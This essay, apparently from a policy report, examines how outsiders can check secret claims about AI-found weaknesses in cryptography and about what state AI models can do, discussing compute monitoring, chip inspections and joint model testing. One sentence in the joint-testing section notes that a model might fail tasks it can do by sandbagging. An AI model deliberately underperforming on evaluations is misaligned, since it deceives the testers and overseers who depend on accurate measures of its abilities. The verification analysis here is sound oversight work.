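Outsiders have much less evidence when a government and its contractors keep a capability secret. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, told operators of sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. In the warning, reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the NSA referred to recent discoveries by AI companies that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but it didn't name the systems.

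Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) gave a few more details. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and had reported them to the US government. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. They don't affect the new post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. The companies are keeping their methods and the exact dates of discovery private, and adding safeguards so that their models won't help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

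*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private talks began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google reportedly told officials that they had not broken encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power, and the government then asked them to pause. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report published by Geo News, cites two unnamed people who say that all three companies did. According to them, Anthropic has paused since October and Google paused in November.

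Outsiders tried to work out the rest. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, whom Tsai quotes, inferred from the NSA's recommendations that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. He also inferred that the attack works on ordinary computers, because the NSA mentioned no progress in building quantum ones. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed, and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes how, without a full official account, people came to fear that banks were days from disaster.

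The evidence is stronger for some parts of this story than for others:

| Statement | Who supports it | What the public can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has found a new weakness in cryptography now in use | The NSA, the UK's cyber agency and both companies | Probably true |
| AI models played a major part in finding it | Mainly the two companies | Plausible, given their published results, but unchecked |
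| It is not an immediate threat | Both companies and UK officials | Depends on the cost of an attack, which nobody has published |
| It affects 256-bit elliptic curves | Valsorda's inference and Prince's advice | A reasonable guess |
| All three companies paused their research | Unnamed sources; VandeHei thought it unclear whether all had | Probably true of some work, but the extent is unknown |

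The supporters of the first statement are less independent than they look. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, as saying the discovery was new and valid. But his agency had heard of it from its American partner through classified channels, and he didn't say whether British experts had reproduced it. The two companies' separate discoveries are better evidence, although their statement doesn't make clear whether they found the same weakness.

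Both companies also sell AI models and benefit from looking powerful. But they probably believe what they say, because they are moving up the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027, which is expensive.

"Weakness" could describe attacks of very different severity. The best published attack on a 256-bit elliptic curve takes roughly 2<sup>128</sup> steps. A machine performing a billion billion steps a second would need about 11 trillion years to finish it. The same machine would finish a hypothetical attack of 2<sup>90</sup> steps in 39 years and one of 2<sup>70</sup> steps in 20 minutes. An expert could honestly call the curve weaker in either case, but only the 20-minute attack would be an emergency.

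The NSA's record gives outsiders reasons both to trust it and to distrust it. In the 1970s, IBM designed the cipher DES with advice from the NSA and kept some of the reasons for its design secret. Many outsiders suspected a back door. Around 1990, academics discovered a powerful method of attack and found that DES was unusually resistant to it, so in that respect the secret advice had been good. But in 2014 NIST withdrew a random number generator that the NSA had promoted, after leaked documents strengthened suspicions that it contained a back door. In both cases, outsiders needed years to find out whether they could trust the design.

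Quantum computers already gave people who run websites a reason to switch to post-quantum cryptography. A further warning from several credible bodies is enough to justify switching sooner, even if they don't know who is right. But new limits on research would need stronger evidence, because they would stop the people who could check the claim from doing so.

According to Reuters' sources, the NSA is considering whether to require security clearances and claim the right to see important findings first. Some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that foreign companies would do the research themselves.

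How harmful a pause would be depends on how far behind China is in AI capability, which is disputed. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. Two months is about two thirds of a 90-day lead, but a quarter of the eight-month lead that CAISI estimated in April. The two estimates have different dates and may measure different abilities, so neither is clearly right for cryptography.

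Secrecy also removes most of the rivalry that helped check claims in quantum computing. A foreign government that found the same weakness would want to use it rather than publish it. The new findings concern cryptography in use, so the companies can't simply publish them, as Anthropic did with its attack on HAWK. They could at least publish hash commitments. The US government could also let a few independent cryptographers, some from other countries, examine the attack and report whether it is real and roughly what it would cost. The government should set a date for publishing the details, once the most important systems have moved to the new standards.

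VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Without knowing what those tests were, outsiders can't tell whether officials were too cautious or not cautious enough. Publishing the number of models tested and rejected, and the general type of risk involved, would reveal little to an attacker.

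### Promises not to build something

A government might also promise that it has not built a dangerous system, or that a system it has built lacks a dangerous ability. The quantum disputes offer little help in checking either promise. Anyone with a computer can try to refute a claim of quantum advantage by writing a better program, but the evidence about whether a government has a secret model is in that government's own buildings, which outsiders may not be able to enter.

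Researchers have therefore looked more to arms control. Their proposals mostly combine inspections, monitoring of computing power and tests that both sides run together.

*Monitoring of computing power* relies on the large number of specialised chips needed to train a leading model. Suppose a treaty banned training runs of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A run of that size would take a little over three months on 30,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second in practice. So many chips would be hard to hide because they need a large building and a lot of electricity.

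In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what declared chips are doing:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a record of the model weights in its memory.
2. The owner keeps enough information about each training run for inspectors to confirm that it produced those weights.
3. Governments track new chips from the factory, so that nobody can build up a large secret stock.

Inspectors wouldn't need to examine every chip. If 1% of the chips in a data centre took part in a banned run, a random sample of 299 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The calculation is the same as for a model that fails 299 attempts, and it has a similar weakness, because inspectors can sample only the chips on the register.

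*Inspection* could help find those chips. Inspectors might follow up unexplained electricity use, satellite images of new buildings, or reports from employees. They would be most likely to find large facilities. A state could still hide a small one, or say a military site is too sensitive to visit.

Limits on computing power are also a poor guide to what existing models can do. Further training with 1% of the computing power in the example would take 1,000 chips about a month. Claude used so little computing power to find the attack on HAWK that no inspector would notice it in an ordinary data centre. An agreement that limited only large training runs could therefore miss new abilities that people get from old models.

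*Jointly run tests* address this directly. Experts from both countries could test a model in a secure building and release only an agreed result. The host might supply a weaker model than the one it uses, so the testers would need to check that the tested model's weights match the records on the host's chips. The visiting country's choice of tasks would also reveal what it worries about. And the model could still fail tasks it can do, either because the testers elicited its abilities badly or because it was sandbagging.

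A treaty would need checks that work against deception by a government. Even for companies, the audits that Brundage and colleagues designed to rule out such deception are not yet feasible. For now, monitoring could probably give states reasonable confidence that a rival hasn't secretly completed a very large training run, but it couldn't give them much confidence that the rival's existing models lack a particular ability.

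### Joint tests by national institutes

National AI institutes already test models together, mostly among allies. In 2025, institutes from Singapore, Japan, the UK and six other members of an international network ran a joint exercise on AI agents. Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led tests on cybersecurity. The organisers were more interested in problems with the testing methods than in the models' scores, so the exercise is better evidence that institutes can share tests than that they get the same results.

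The UK and US institutes' test of Kimi K3 produced a more definite result, but the institutes share the headline figure of 32.2%. It doesn't show how closely two teams would agree if each chose its own prompts and tools without seeing the other's work. Measuring that disagreement would help show how much a score depends on the tester.

Public weights make such a comparison possible even between rivals. For example, the US and Chinese governments could each have a team test Kimi K3.1 Pro and a US open-weight model on the same 100 tasks, with equal budgets. Each team would publish a hash of its results before seeing the other's. If a model's true success rate were 50%, chance would make the two teams' scores for it differ by more than about 14 percentage points only one time in twenty. A larger difference would probably mean that one team had got better performance from the model. As long as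 that team hadn't used a shortcut, its higher score would be the better estimate of what the model can do, whichever country the team came from.
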